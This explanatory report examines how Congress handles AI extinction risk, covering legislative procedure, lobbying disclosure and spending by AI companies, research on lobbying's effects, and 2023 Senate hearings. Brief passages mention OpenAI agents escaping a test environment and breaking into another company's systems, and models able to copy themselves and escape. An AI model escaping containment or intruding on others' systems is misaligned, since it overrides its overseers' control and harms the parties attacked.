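# AI Extinction Risk in the US Congress: Company Influence, Other Obstacles, and Tactics

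## How Congress acts on a risk and how companies can influence it

Since 2023 a number of AI researchers, campaigners and company executives have asked the United States Congress to guard against extinction risk, the possibility that AI causes the death of all humans. Catastrophic risk is a wider term that covers any event with mass death or very large damage. One common fear is that companies will build superintelligence, AI that surpasses humans across most cognitive tasks, and that it pursues aims nobody intended and cannot be stopped. Another is that people will use AI to make a weapon such as an engineered pathogen. The best-known public expression of the concern is the one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*, released on 30 May 2023 by the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit. It calls reducing the risk of extinction from AI "a global priority alongside other societal-scale risks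 such as pandemics and nuclear war". Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most prominent scientists in the field, signed it. So did Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who run three of the frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models. Representative Ted Lieu of California also signed. The statement gives no probability and proposes no law, so people with very different politics could sign it.

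Many people in the field did not sign. *Statement on AI Extinction*, a forum post that announced the release, noted that executives from Microsoft and Google had signed but none from Meta. Yann LeCun, who was then Meta's chief AI scientist and had shared computing's Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, publicly dismissed the fear of extinction. Other critics, including the AI ethics researcher Timnit Gebru, argue that talk of extinction draws attention away from harms that AI already does. The Los Angeles Times, in the headline of *Big names in AI warn of risk of extinction from technology* (2023), asked whether the warning was a marketing ploy. That suspicion fits the executives who signed better than the university professors. The disagreement itself probably matters most to Congress, because a member who would rather wait can find an eminent scientist who agrees.

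### The path of a bill

Only a member of the House or Senate can introduce a bill, such as one requiring AI developers to test their models for dangerous capabilities before release, though a company or campaign group may have drafted the text. The bill then goes to the committee with jurisdiction over its subject, or sometimes to several committees in the House. According to *Introduction to the Legislative Process in the U.S. Congress* (2025), a guide by the nonpartisan Congressional Research Service, each committee receives far more bills than it can pursue in any detail, and the chair decides which ones get formal attention. Chairs always come from the majority party. Republicans have held both chambers and the presidency since January 2025, and the November 2026 elections decide which party holds the chairs from January 2027. A chair who dislikes the testing bill can block it without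 a vote by leaving it off the agenda, because bills that haven't become law die when the two-year Congress ends.

If the chair takes up the bill, the committee may hold a hearing, where invited witnesses comment, and then a markup, where members amend the text and vote on sending it to the full chamber. Committees rarely hold a markup unless they expect the bill to succeed, so a markup is a much stronger sign of progress than a hearing. A committee can hold a hearing on a topic with no bill before it, and a bill can advance without a hearing.

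The majority leadership controls the schedule on the House floor. It can bring up a bill under "suspension of the rules", which allows 40 minutes of debate and no floor amendments but requires the support of two-thirds of those voting. Or it can ask the Rules Committee, where the majority has nine seats to the minority's four, to set special terms for debate, after which a simple majority can pass the bill. If the Speaker wants neither option, even a bill with majority support can go without a vote unless 218 members sign a discharge petition to force one, which seldom happens.

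Senators can block a bill by making it take too much floor time. A simple majority cannot end debate on most questions, so opponents can filibuster by threatening to keep debate going indefinitely. Supporters usually need 60 of the 100 senators to end debate, in a vote called cloture, and they may need one such vote to start work on the bill and another to finish it. Forty-one senators can therefore stop a bill that 59 want. Even one senator can delay a bill, because the Senate does much of its business by unanimous consent. A senator who warns the majority leader of an objection has placed a "hold", and the leader must then spend days of floor time on the bill or move on to something else.

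Both chambers must pass identical text. The President then has ten days, Sundays excluded, to sign or veto it, and a veto stands unless two-thirds of those voting in each chamber override it. Overrides are rare, so Congress typically has to accommodate the President's position earlier in the process, according to the Congressional Research Service. White House opposition can therefore stop an AI bill before Congress passes it.

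This process favours opponents of a bill, who need to stop it at only one of these points. Most bills fail without anyone having fought them, so an AI bill's failure is not in itself evidence that AI companies killed it. Companies face the same obstacles when they want a law, such as one that preempts, or overrides, state laws on the same subject.

### Must-pass bills

Members can get around some of these obstacles by attaching a measure to a bill that Congress passes nearly every year because the consequences of failing to pass it are too serious. The usual example is the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual law on military policy, which has been enacted every year for more than six decades. Bills that fund the government are another. The attached measure needs no floor time or presidential signature of its own, and a President who objects to it must either accept it or veto the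 whole bill.

Attaching a provision to another bill is easier in the Senate, where most amendments do not have to concern the bill's subject. In the House they do, unless the special terms for debate waive that rule. Leaders of the relevant committees and of the parties then negotiate the final text between the chambers, largely in private, and can drop a provision without a recorded vote on it. This gives a well-connected opponent a late chance to kill a measure that has already passed one chamber.

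A budget reconciliation bill, a different kind of vehicle, can pass the Senate by simple majority instead of 60 votes, but Senate rules let opponents strike provisions that do not change federal spending or revenue. Both vehicles are as open to an industry that wants to block state AI laws as to advocates who want safety rules.

### Inside a congressional office

People who come to talk about AI seldom meet the member of Congress. PauseAI's *US Lobbying Guide*, a manual for volunteers campaigning to halt AI development, recommends visiting the Washington office, which handles policy, rather than the district office, which mostly helps constituents with their own problems. Visitors can expect to wait four to six weeks for a meeting of about half an hour with one or more staffers. If they ask whether the member will support a bill, the staffer will probably say that they can't speak for the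 member and will follow up later.

That staffer is usually a legislative assistant, who reports to a legislative director and a chief of staff. Few legislative assistants work only on technology. *From Fellows to Staffers* (2025), published by TechCongress, a programme that places technologists in Congress, lists the duties of several former fellows in their new jobs. A legislative assistant to Representative Jan Schakowsky covers labor and trade, commerce and manufacturing, consumer protection, telecommunications and emerging technologies. A policy adviser to Senator Cynthia Lummis has a narrower portfolio of AI, technology, innovation, export controls and permits for data centres. These former fellows were hired for their technical background, so the ordinary office probably has less technical expertise. Congress has 535 voting members, plus its committees, and the programme counts 35 of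 its alumni as staffers there.

House staff grew only slightly, from 8,831 in 1977 to 9,247 in 2023, but staff who work for members moved from committees to personal offices (Petersen 2023, *House of Representatives Staff Levels, 1977-2023*). Because committees hold much of the expertise on policy, Congress has likely lost more knowledge than the totals suggest. In *When Interns Become Infrastructure*, Omar Awan, a former House official who now runs a staffing-data firm, puts legislative staff at about 21 percent of the workforce in House members' offices and interns and other temporary staff at about 19 percent. House members may employ up to 18 permanent staff, and a fifth of that is about four people to cover every subject on which the member votes. Awan also finds that the main entry-level jobs fell from about 1,883 in 2016 to 1,574 in 2025, while more than 5,750 interns worked in members'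 offices during 2025. Only 13 percent of interns since 2009 have stayed in the House or returned.

Turnover makes this worse, though a current rate for all of Congress is hard to find. Awan told House appropriators in *Testimony of Omar Awan* (2026) that offices lose expertise and legislative capacity when turnover is high, but he didn't give a rate. *Congress and State Legislatures 2025 in Review*, from LegiStorm, a company that sells data on congressional staff, reports nearly 75 percent more turnover in Republican than in Democratic House offices in 2025. Members are leaving too. Brookings' *House retirement wave signals deep institutional frustration* (2026) reports that 56 were stepping down from the House as of April, the most in over three decades. An advocate or lobbyist who spends a year teaching an office about AI may have to start again with new people.

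Congress has little technical knowledge to begin with. *Building Science and Technology Expertise in Congress* (Kornberg and Kinsella, 2023) cites a 2016 survey in which 81 percent of senior staffers said access to high-quality nonpartisan expertise was very important, but only 24 percent were very satisfied with what they had. Access may have improved since then. The Congressional Management Foundation's *State of the Congress 2024* (2024) found signs of improvement between 2022 and 2023, but only 138 of the more than 2,700 senior staffers invited took part. A trainer of congressional staff, interviewed for AEI's *Can Congress Use AI*, says many staffers have still never logged on to ChatGPT, and blames full calendars more than lack of interest.

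### The channels of company influence

Lobbying is the most visible channel and has the most detailed disclosure rules. The Clerk of the House's *Lobbying Disclosure Act Guidance* (2025) defines a lobbyist as someone who is paid by a client, makes more than one lobbying contact, and spends at least 20 percent of their time for that client on lobbying over any three months. A company with its own lobbyists must register once it spends more than $16,000 on lobbying in a quarter. An outside lobbying firm must register for each client that pays it more than $3,500. Each quarter, both report their estimated lobbying spending or income, the issues and bill numbers, the chambers and agencies they contacted, and the lobbyists who worked on each issue.

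These reports do not have to include the names of the members or staffers contacted, or which side of a bill the client took. An entry showing that a company lobbied on an AI safety bill could therefore reflect support, opposition or a request to change one word. A chief executive who meets senators but spends less than a fifth of his or her time on lobbying is not named, though the cost of that lobbying counts towards the company's reported expenses. Under the standard reporting method, a company also leaves out what it spends on advertisements urging citizens to contact Congress. Companies and trade associations may instead use a tax-law method that counts such grassroots campaigns and the lobbying of state and local officials, so two companies' totals may not cover the same activities.

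Trade associations let companies lobby together, and often let a company avoid being the public face of an unpopular position. A member company that files its own lobbying report must include the share of its dues that the association spends on lobbying. The association also reports that spending, so adding the two figures counts some money twice. The association does not have to list a company as an affiliate in its filing if the company only pays dues and does not help plan or direct the lobbying.

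Campaign money falls under separate law. Corporations may not give to federal candidates from their own funds. Their executives and other employees can give limited amounts, directly or through a company's political action committee, and the Federal Election Commission publishes the names of all but small donors. Registered lobbyists and the organisations that employ them also report their political contributions twice a year. A super PAC may raise unlimited sums from corporations and individuals and spend them on elections, as long as it does not give to candidates or coordinate its spending with them. Super PACs must name their donors, but many politically active nonprofits do not have to name theirs publicly. When one of these nonprofits gives to a super PAC, the filing lists the nonprofit but not the people or companies that funded it. Advocates of AI regulation can use all of these methods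 too.

Companies also hire people who have worked in Congress. LegiStorm's *Revolving Door in Congress* counts 866 members and staffers who moved to lobbying or related private-sector jobs in 2025, a record and 60 percent more than in 2024. Another 125 lobbyists moved the other way. Those figures cover every industry, and moves typically rise in the year after a presidential election. Pay is one obvious reason to leave. The Congressional Research Service's *Staff Pay, Selected Positions in House Member and Committee Offices, 2024* gives a median of $78,605 for a House legislative assistant, in 2025 dollars. Former senators must wait two years before they lobby Congress, and former House members one year. Senior staffers also face a one-year restriction. When lobbyists first register for a client, they must list any senior executive-branch or congressional post they held in the previous 20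 years. In an example from the official guidance, a former chief of staff waits out her one-year restriction, then calls her old boss to ask about the status of a bill. Although she raises only routine matters, the Clerk presumes that her client expects the call to be part of an effort to influence the member.

Expertise is the hardest channel of influence to trace. From 1972 Congress had its own Office of Technology Assessment, which produced some 750 reports in 23 years, according to Transformer's *How to fill Congress’s AI knowledge gap*. Congress stopped funding it in 1995. The Belfer Center, a research centre at Harvard, lists lobbyists and industry associations among the outside sources that staff now use for technical advice, along with universities, think tanks and the National Academies. Companies have an unusual advantage in advising on frontier AI because they know things about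 their own models that no outsider can check. Some of this contact is disclosed. Research that a company prepares for use in lobbying counts as a lobbying expense, and House staffers must disclose trips that private sponsors pay for. Files published by the Clerk of the House (2025) include a staffer's trip paid for by the Consumer Technology Association, a trade body. Another file, from the Clerk of the House (2026), contains an invitation to a three-day seminar on the future of AI for senior staff, which the Massachusetts Institute of Technology offered to pay for. A company's gift to a university or think tank whose scholars later brief Congress would ordinarily appear in neither kind of filing.

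### Access, persuasion, position and vote

When people say a company or campaign "influenced Congress", they may mean any of four things, and evidence for one is often poor evidence for the next.

Access is a meeting, a returned call or a chance to testify at a hearing. It is the easiest to document and to overrate, because offices see visitors all day without committing to anything. Persuasion is a change in what a member or staffer believes. Nobody can observe it directly, and a member who agrees with a company may have done so before its lobbyist visited or its executives gave money.

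A public position is something a member may later have to answer for, such as a speech, a letter or co-sponsorship of a bill. Lieu's signature on the 2023 statement is an example. Members who take a position are not always persuaded of the risk. PauseAI advises its volunteers to connect AI to whatever the legislator already cares about, such as jobs or national security, and a member recruited that way might co-sponsor a safety bill while thinking extinction far-fetched. A position can also commit a member to little, because members can co-sponsor a bill knowing that the chair will never schedule it.

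A vote is the only one of the four that can make law. It is also imperfect evidence, since members vote with their party, or for a large package despite one provision they dislike. Both chambers also settle many questions by voice vote, which leaves no record of how each member voted. A bill that stays in committee never gets a floor vote, so for most AI bills a member's public position is the last stage at which an outsider can detect any change.

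## What AI companies spend on lobbying and what lobbying is known to buy

In the summer of 2023, the frontier developers hardly lobbied Congress. Axios (2023), a news site that follows the quarterly lobbying disclosures, reported that Anthropic spent at least $50,000 between July and September, while Meta spent $5.1 million and Amazon $4.3 million. OpenAI first filed its own disclosure for the following quarter. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic spent $2.11 million, OpenAI $1.53 million, and Nvidia, which designs most of the chips that frontier developers use, $2.15 million. These were records for all three companies, though Meta had spent nearly three times as much as any of them in the previous quarter.

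### Spending since 2023

Federal lobbying spending, in millions of dollars (dashes mark gaps in the figures):

| Company | Jul–Sep 2023 | All 2024 | All 2025 | Jan–Mar 2026 | Apr–Jun 2026 | Jul–Sep 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | 5.1 | – | 26.29 | 7.08 | 5.99 | – |
| Amazon | 4.3 | – | 17.89 | – | – | – |
| Google (Alphabet) | 3.0 | about 14.8 | 13.10 or 16.62 | – | 3.57 or 5.3 | – |
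| Microsoft | 2.3 | about 10.3 | 10.1 | at least 2 | 2.69 or 3 | at least 2 |
| Nvidia | – | 0.64 | 4.9 | 1.29 | 1.25 | 2.15 |
| Anthropic | at least 0.05 | – | 3.1 | 1.56 | 1.97 | 2.11 |
| OpenAI | – | 1.76 | 2.99 | 1.02 | 1.20 | 1.53 |

Most of the 2026 figures come from the filings or from sources that copied them. For January to March, Nvidia's and Anthropic's amounts come from their own disclosures (Nvidia, 2026; Anthropic, 2026), Meta's from a copy by the data site Quiver Quantitative (2026), and OpenAI's from the Revolving Door Project, a critic of corporate influence in government. The April to June figures come from Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026) and *Lobbying Disclosures Reveal Big Tech Spends More Than $230,000 per Day* (2026) by Issue One, a group that campaigns to limit money in politics. The figures in the last column come from the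 news site Infobae (2026), except Microsoft's minimum, which comes from UA.News' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia spent record sums on lobbying in the US* (2026).

The annual totals are patchier. *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, gives the 2025 figures for Meta, Amazon and Nvidia and the lower one for Alphabet, Google's parent. Raw Story reports Issue One's higher figure for Alphabet and its figure for Microsoft, along with the percentage changes used to calculate the 2024 amounts. Anthropic's 2025 total is from Quartz (2026). OpenAI's totals are sums of quarterly amounts from Ithildin, an online database with no named author, and, for the last quarter of 2025, from OpenAI's *Lobbying Report* (2026). The two Alphabet figures differ by more than rounding would explain, but some counts may include subsidiaries that others leave out.

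Even with these gaps, lobbying spending is clearly rising. OpenAI spent more in the first nine months of 2026 than in all of 2025, and so did Anthropic, by a wide margin. Nvidia's spending rose more than sevenfold between 2024 and 2025. The older companies' spending was already high and grew slowly. Meta spent about $13.1 million in the first half of 2026, nearly as much as OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent in nine months.

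Each filing gives one sum for all of a company's lobbying, so none of these totals shows spending on AI alone. Meta's filing for early 2026, for example, also covers encryption, political advertising, digital taxes and trade agreements. The totals for Anthropic and OpenAI are a better guide to spending on AI lobbying because those companies sell little except AI.

The companies have also hired more lobbyists. OpenSecrets, a nonprofit that tracks political money, counted three lobbyists for OpenAI in 2023 and 18 in 2024. Fortune (2026) reported that 307 lobbyists worked for Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, Anthropic and OpenAI in the first quarter of 2026, and Issue One counted 324 in the second. Alphabet had 111 of those and Meta 86. Most large companies hire several outside firms in addition to their own employees, and 31 of the 324 worked at firms that represented at least two of the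 six companies. Many of these lobbyists spend only part of their time on any one client, so Issue One's comparison of one lobbyist for every 1.5 members of Congress overstates the size of the companies' lobbying effort.

Trade associations also spend money on lobbying. Issue One lists $440,000 from TechNet and $60,000 from NetChoice for the second quarter of 2026. Nvidia lists TechNet and the Information Technology Industry Council among its memberships.

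Companies outside the technology industry also lobby on AI. In 2023 Axios found that Coca-Cola, Nike and the major sports leagues had listed AI as a lobbying issue. More than 500 organisations did so in the first half of 2025, almost double the number two years earlier, according to a Financial Times analysis summarised in PYMNTS's *AI Regulations Bring Deluge of Lobbying Efforts to DC* (2025). Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead* estimates that Washington lobbyists received almost $130 million for AI-related work in 2025. That total probably reflects how many clients mention AI, since a hospital chain worried about billing software could count towards it.

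AI safety advocates also lobby, but with less money. The Open Philanthropy Action Fund, whose sister organisation is a major funder of AI safety research, filed two reports for the second quarter of 2026, each showing $110,000 paid to one lobbying firm, according to Legis1. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI Action, told reporters that all the money is on the side of no regulation. He is right about the imbalance but overstates it, since Anthropic has publicly backed some binding rules for frontier developers.

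### The issues the companies named

In its report for the end of 2025, OpenAI described most of its lobbying in eight words covering AI, cloud computing and infrastructure, cybersecurity and copyright. By the third quarter of 2026, it also listed cybersecurity assessments of frontier models, oversight of AI safety, and antitrust protection for companies that share information with competitors. These additions came after OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment in July and broke into another company's systems.

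Anthropic writes much longer entries. Its *Lobbying Report* (2026) for April to June lists a dozen numbered bills, including the AI OVERWATCH Act and the Chip Security Act (both on chip exports), two bills on children's online safety and two on military AI. It also lists the annual defense authorization, energy infrastructure, health care, jobs, and "distillation", which means training a model on the outputs of another company's model. Much of the same text is repeated under separate headings for computing, science and defense, so anyone who counts entries will count the same issue several times.

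Nvidia's first-quarter report lists three bills about who may buy or use its chips, as well as the defense authorization. It gives only broad subjects under energy, labour, computing and defence, where it states that no specific legislation was pending. Meta's in-house lobbyists worked on child safety, privacy, AI transparency and energy in the second quarter. Google, Microsoft and Amazon lobby on a similarly wide range of issues. Axios' *Meta tops spending again as AI lobbying heats up* (2025) summarises these as AI, content moderation, digital taxes, privacy, online safety, copyright and European technology rules.

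None of these entries mentions extinction, although "AI oversight" could include it. Some advocacy groups explicitly name uncontrolled superintelligence in their filings. The companies' entries show a steady interest in must-pass bills. Axios (2024) found that technology companies lobbied on the defense authorization and year-end spending packages in 2024, when lawmakers expected little else to pass before the new Congress.

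### Checking one quarter's total

The three companies' filings for July to September 2026 add up to $5.79 million, but the watchdog Project On Government Oversight (POGO) put their combined spending at about $7.5 million in *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026). Infobae reports both numbers and attributes the difference to accounting methods.

On the disclosure form, the standard method is Method A and the tax-law method is Method C. Method C adds state lobbying and grassroots campaigns but covers contacts with a narrower group of executive-branch officials. Method B is the equivalent for certain nonprofits. Anthropic and OpenAI use Method A, and Nvidia uses Method C. Nvidia's total is only $40,000 higher than Anthropic's, so the difference in methods makes it unsafe to conclude that Nvidia spent more.

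But the reporting methods can't explain the missing $1.7 million. Each company applies its method before it reports a number, so the three reported numbers add up to $5.79 million whichever methods the companies used. POGO must have included money from somewhere else.

POGO's total rose 23 percent from the second quarter, which implies a second-quarter total of about $6.1 million. The companies' own filings for that quarter add up to $4.42 million. The gap was therefore about $1.7 million in both quarters, even though the companies' own spending rose 31 percent.

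Nvidia's figures support the same conclusion. Infobae reports that Nvidia has spent $6.04 million so far in 2026, but the company's three quarterly filings add up to $4.69 million, about $450,000 less per quarter. Infobae also reports that Nvidia's quarterly spending grew by 53.5 percent, while the filings show a rise of 72 percent, from $1.25 million to $2.15 million. An extra payment of about $450,000 every quarter would explain both discrepancies, because adding it to both quarterly figures reduces the rise to 53 percent.

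Fees to outside lobbying firms fit that description, because clients often pay a fixed retainer and the firms file separate reports. OpenAI, for example, reported $1.02 million for a quarter in which it also paid the firm Miller Strategies. Other published totals differ in a similar way. Legis1 puts Anthropic's in-house spending for the third quarter of 2025 at $1.01 million, while the Washington Examiner's *AI giant’s lobbyist spending exploded as it clashed with Trump administration* gives $1.18 million. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI spent $1.8 million in the first half of 2025, but OpenAI's own reports total $1.18 million.

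This is still an inference about POGO's method. If it is correct, the $7.5 million probably counts some money twice, because a company that files its own report is supposed to include what it pays outside firms. The lower figure is safer unless a company has left those fees out. Reports can also overstate spending. ProPublica, an investigative newsroom that publishes a database of disclosures, warns that some organisations include state lobbying or other legal work that doesn't belong in the total.

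Even a correct total wouldn't show which side of a bill a company was on. Anthropic and Nvidia both list the AI OVERWATCH Act, and their entries look alike, although the two companies have taken opposite public positions on chip exports. A researcher has to find a company's side from letters, testimony or statements. The filings also don't divide spending between bills, so nobody can work out what Anthropic spent on military AI as opposed to children's safety. Exame (2026) points out in its account of the same quarter that a payment doesn't show any result either.

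### Money and outcomes

The 2009 book *Lobbying and Policy Change*, the broadest study of lobbying in Washington, found only a weak link between a side's resources and its success. The political scientist Frank Baumgartner and four co-authors sampled lobbyists from disclosure reports and asked which issue they had worked on most recently. This produced 98 issues, most of which received little news coverage. The researchers interviewed more than 300 lobbyists and officials and followed the issues for up to four years, from the end of Bill Clinton's presidency into the start of George W. Bush's. By the end, policy had not changed at all on about six in ten of the issues.

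The link is weak partly because the sides were mixed coalitions, and wealthy organisations often opposed one another. Existing policy also already reflected earlier fights, which the better-funded groups had often won. A company that likes the present rules can be powerful without winning anything new. On extinction risk, Congress has set no binding limits on frontier developers, which suits a company that wants none.

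Lobbying can be worth its cost even when it has only a small effect. In *Policy Influence and Private Returns from Lobbying in the Energy Sector* (2016), the economist Karam Kang modelled lobbying on all federal energy legislation in the 2007–2008 Congress. She found that spending had a very small effect on whether a policy became law, but estimated the average return at more than 130 percent because each policy was worth so much to the firms. Those numbers depend on her model of how firms decide what to spend. The general point applies easily to AI, since the $1.53 million a quarter that OpenAI spends on lobbying is trivial compared with what it would lose if a law delayed a new model by a month.

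Lobbying on opposite sides of a bill does not necessarily cancel out. In *The social cost of lobbying over climate policy* (2019), Kyle Meng and Ashwin Rode studied the Waxman-Markey climate bill, which passed the House in 2009 and died in the Senate. They estimated which firms would gain or lose from the bill by tracking how share prices moved as its chances changed on a prediction market, then matched these estimates to the firms' lobbying. Lobbying lowered the bill's chance of becoming law by an estimated 13 percentage points, and it was more effective per dollar for firms that expected to lose than for firms that expected to gain. This is only one bill, and the estimate relies on a good deal of modelling, but the case is probably the closest precedent for a fight in which some of the regulated companies want regulation.

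### Access and connections

The evidence that money buys access is stronger because it includes a randomised experiment. For *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials* (2016), Joshua Kalla and David Broockman worked with a political organisation that asked 191 congressional offices for meetings about a bill. Everyone who would attend had given money to political campaigns. The organisation told some offices, chosen at random, that the attendees were local donors, and told the rest only that they were local constituents. Members of Congress and their top staff were three to four times as likely to make themselves available when their office was told the attendees were donors.

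Random assignment rules out the possibility that donors got meetings because they already agreed with the member. But the experiment did not test whether the meetings changed anyone's mind, and the visitors were individuals, whereas a company's lobbyist may get meetings in other ways.

One of those routes is knowing the people in the office. *Revolving Door Lobbyists* (Jordi Blanes i Vidal, Mirko Draca and Christian Fons-Rosen, 2012) found that lobbyists who had once worked for a senator brought in 24 percent less revenue after that senator left office. The drop was immediate and lasting, and it was larger for lobbyists connected to senators with more seniority and more important committee seats. A senator's departure doesn't change what a lobbyist knows about tax law or procurement, so the lost revenue suggests that clients had been paying for the connection.

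Marianne Bertrand, Matilde Bombardini and Francesco Trebbi found that expertise also matters, though less than connections. Their 2014 paper, *Is It Whom You Know or What You Know?*, used lobbyists' campaign donations as a sign of whom they knew. When a member of Congress moved to a new committee, lobbyists connected to that member tended to take up the new committee's issues, which an expert in the old subject would have little reason to do. The study also identified a group of specialists to whom even politicians of the other party listened. Connections brought higher pay more consistently than expertise did.

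AI companies also hire lobbyists with government connections. At least three of the seven lobbyists in Anthropic's filing for early 2026 had held senior or committee posts in Congress, and one of them had also been the Biden White House's liaison to the Senate. Four of Nvidia's five lobbyists listed earlier government posts. One had been legislative director to Representative Michael McCaul, who chaired the House committee that handles export controls. Lobbyists with no listed post may still have held one, because companies need not repeat a lobbyist's old posts in every report.

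These studies show what clients are willing to pay for, but clients could be wrong about its value. They could also be paying to learn early what a committee plans to do, which helps a business even if the lobbying doesn't change the bill.

### Help for members who already agree

Lobbyists often visit members who already agree with them, even though undecided members and opponents would be the better targets if the main goal were to change minds. *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy*, a 2006 theoretical paper by Richard Hall and Alan Deardorff, offers an explanation.

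In Hall and Deardorff's model, a member of Congress cares about several issues but has limited time and staff, so effort spent on AI can't go to veterans' health care. A lobbyist supplies draft text, analysis, vote counts and witnesses, which let the member do more on AI with the same staff. This help subsidizes the member's work rather than trying to change how much the member cares about AI. The subsidy is worth giving only to members who will use it for the lobbyist's purposes, so lobbyists go to allies.

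The theory fits Congress, where one legislative assistant may cover telecommunications, trade and AI together. It also means a company can have real influence without persuading anybody. A member who already disliked a safety bill might otherwise have ignored it, but with a lobbyist's help can offer amendments and delay the markup. Advocates can subsidise their own allies in the same way, which may be fairly cheap if a friendly office has nobody else to draft the bill.

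Information can also shape what staffers believe about the public. For *Legislative Staff and Representation in Congress* (2019), Alexander Hertel-Fernandez, Matto Mildenberger and Leah Stokes surveyed about a hundred senior congressional staffers. They asked what share of constituents supported policies such as background checks for gun buyers and a higher minimum wage, then compared the answers with estimates from opinion polls. Staffers were often badly wrong, and those who relied more on business and conservative groups for policy information had more skewed impressions.

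The sample was small, and staffers with conservative bosses may seek out business groups and also misread the public for reasons unrelated to that contact. None of the questions were about AI. But if staffers hear about AI mostly from the companies, they may well underestimate how worried their constituents are, and a member who underestimates that worry will see less risk in not acting on a bill.

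### Research on AI companies

Kevin Wei and three co-authors interviewed 17 AI policy experts for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, published in 2024. Fifteen described companies influencing which problems policymakers consider, 13 mentioned advocacy such as lobbying, ten mentioned influence over academics, and nine mentioned control of information. The experts worried most about no regulation, weak regulation, or rules that favour some goals over others. The interviews help show where to look for influence, but they record what experts believe happens. An expert may see a company's staff at every workshop without knowing whether anyone took their advice.

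More recent work has concentrated on money. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) compares AI companies with the oil, drug and cryptocurrency industries and argues that AI donors are closely copying the cryptocurrency industry's mix of lobbying and election spending. The centre, which supports tighter limits on political money, puts the amount given to super PACs and similar groups by AI companies, executives and investors for the 2026 elections at more than $180 million, far more than the lobbying totals. A historical comparison can show that one industry is using another's methods, but it cannot isolate the effects of those methods.

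### Telling influence from coincidence

Lobbyists are paid to succeed, so they tend to target bills they can stop and members of Congress who will meet with them. A company may therefore have a long record of spending and winning even if its money didn't affect the results. For example, if 95 of every 100 AI bills would die anyway, a company that spent heavily against all 100 and changed nothing would appear to have won 95 times.

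Lobbying can also look less effective than it is, because companies spend more when they are in trouble and spending may peak just before a defeat. OpenAI's record quarter came after its agents attacked another company, which gave members of Congress new reasons to regulate it. An analyst who saw OpenAI spend more and then lose a vote might conclude that lobbying had backfired, although the company might have lost by more without it.

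Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, told the Financial Times in July 2026 that the industry had lost badly in its effort to stop state regulation but had otherwise had a good quarter, because little else had changed. In a longer version of the interview, published in the Greek business newspaper Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος (*Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*, 2026), she credited the lobbying offensive with keeping federal rules light. She may be right, but Congress usually produces little regulation of anything new, and the White House also favoured a light approach. Showing that lobbying was the cause would require evidence that a particular bill would have advanced without it.

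Nobody can randomly assign lobbyists to real bills. In a single case, the best available evidence of influence is a change to a bill's text that matches a company's private request, a member who switches position after a documented contact, or a participant who describes a deal even though doing so is against their own interest. A donation followed by a vote the member would have cast anyway is very weak evidence.

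### Predictions for the cases

If this research carries over to AI, companies should do best on obscure provisions. Pepper Culpepper's *Quiet Politics and Business Power*, a 2011 study of corporate takeover rules in several rich countries, found that managers usually got their way when voters weren't paying attention, but lost that advantage when the issue became prominent. In Congress, an obscure provision would be a definition or exemption that a few staffers settle in private talks on the defense authorization bill. The prediction is wrong if companies can't win even small changes in those talks.

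Companies probably also get meetings and invitations to testify more easily than groups without money or former staffers on the payroll. Even if they always do, this advantage could still explain few of the outcomes.

AI companies should find it easier to stop a safety bill than to get a law of their own passed. Most bills die, so a blocked safety bill is only weak evidence for this prediction. Cases where the industry needed Congress to act are more informative. If a company got a major new law passed against serious opposition, that would be strong evidence against the prediction.

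Money should matter least when the public is paying attention and opponents are organised, especially if those opponents include people members of Congress already listen to, such as governors or parents' groups. Members then have other sources of information and can expect voters to notice what they do. The attempts to bar states from regulating AI are a good test of this, because companies and opponents of the attempts both cared a great deal about the outcome.

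Splits within the industry should weaken it further. When Anthropic and Nvidia lobby on opposite sides of a chip bill, a member of Congress can side with one technology company against another, and the total AI companies spent on the bill predicts very little about who will win.

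## 2023 and 2024: hearings on AI risk that led to no law

On 16 May 2023, Sam Altman of OpenAI testified to a subcommittee of the Senate Judiciary Committee and asked senators to regulate his industry. In *Testimony before the U.S. Senate*, Altman (2023) suggested that developers should need a licence or registration for models above "a crucial threshold of capabilities" and should test them before release. The Star Herald reported that at the hearing he also proposed an agency that would block models able to copy themselves and escape.

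The subcommittee's chair, Richard Blumenthal, raised extinction by reading out an earlier remark in which Altman called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence (Hendrix, 2023, *Transcript*). Blumenthal suggested that Altman might have been thinking of the effect on jobs, which Blumenthal called his own "biggest nightmare", and Altman answered the question about jobs. When another witness, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, pointed out that Altman still hadn't named his worst fear, Altman replied that the technology could "go quite wrong". Senators would have learned little from this exchange about what a licence was supposed to prevent.

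IBM's witness, Christina Montgomery, proposed "precision regulation", meaning rules for particular uses of AI rather than for the technology itself. Dick Durbin, who chaired the full committee, doubted that Congress would move fast on anything. He said that the founders designed the Senate to slow things down and that its record on new technology was humbling.

### The Insight Forums

Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, thought ordinary committee hearings were not enough for AI. According to Tech Policy Press' *US Senate AI ‘Insight Forum’ Tracker* (2023), he announced a series of "Insight Forums" in June 2023. He ran them with Senators Mike Rounds, Martin Heinrich and Todd Young. The eighth of the nine forums, on 6 December, was about long-term risks and "doomsday scenarios".

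Schumer began by asking everyone for their "p(doom)", the probability that advanced AI will be disastrous for humanity. The answers varied widely and some people declined to give one, according to Axios' *What to know about the last Senate AI forums of this year* (2023). Schumer said afterwards that some participants were less alarmed than he had expected.

The written statements disagreed just as widely. In *Written statement of MIRI CEO Malo Bourgon to the AI Insight Forum*, Bourgon (2023) argued that humans should expect to lose control of the future to very capable general AI. His organization, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), is one of the oldest groups working on that danger. In *Statement to the US Senate AI Insight Forum*, Omaar (2023), writing for a technology policy think tank, treated most doomsday scenarios as fears about a "god-like" AI.

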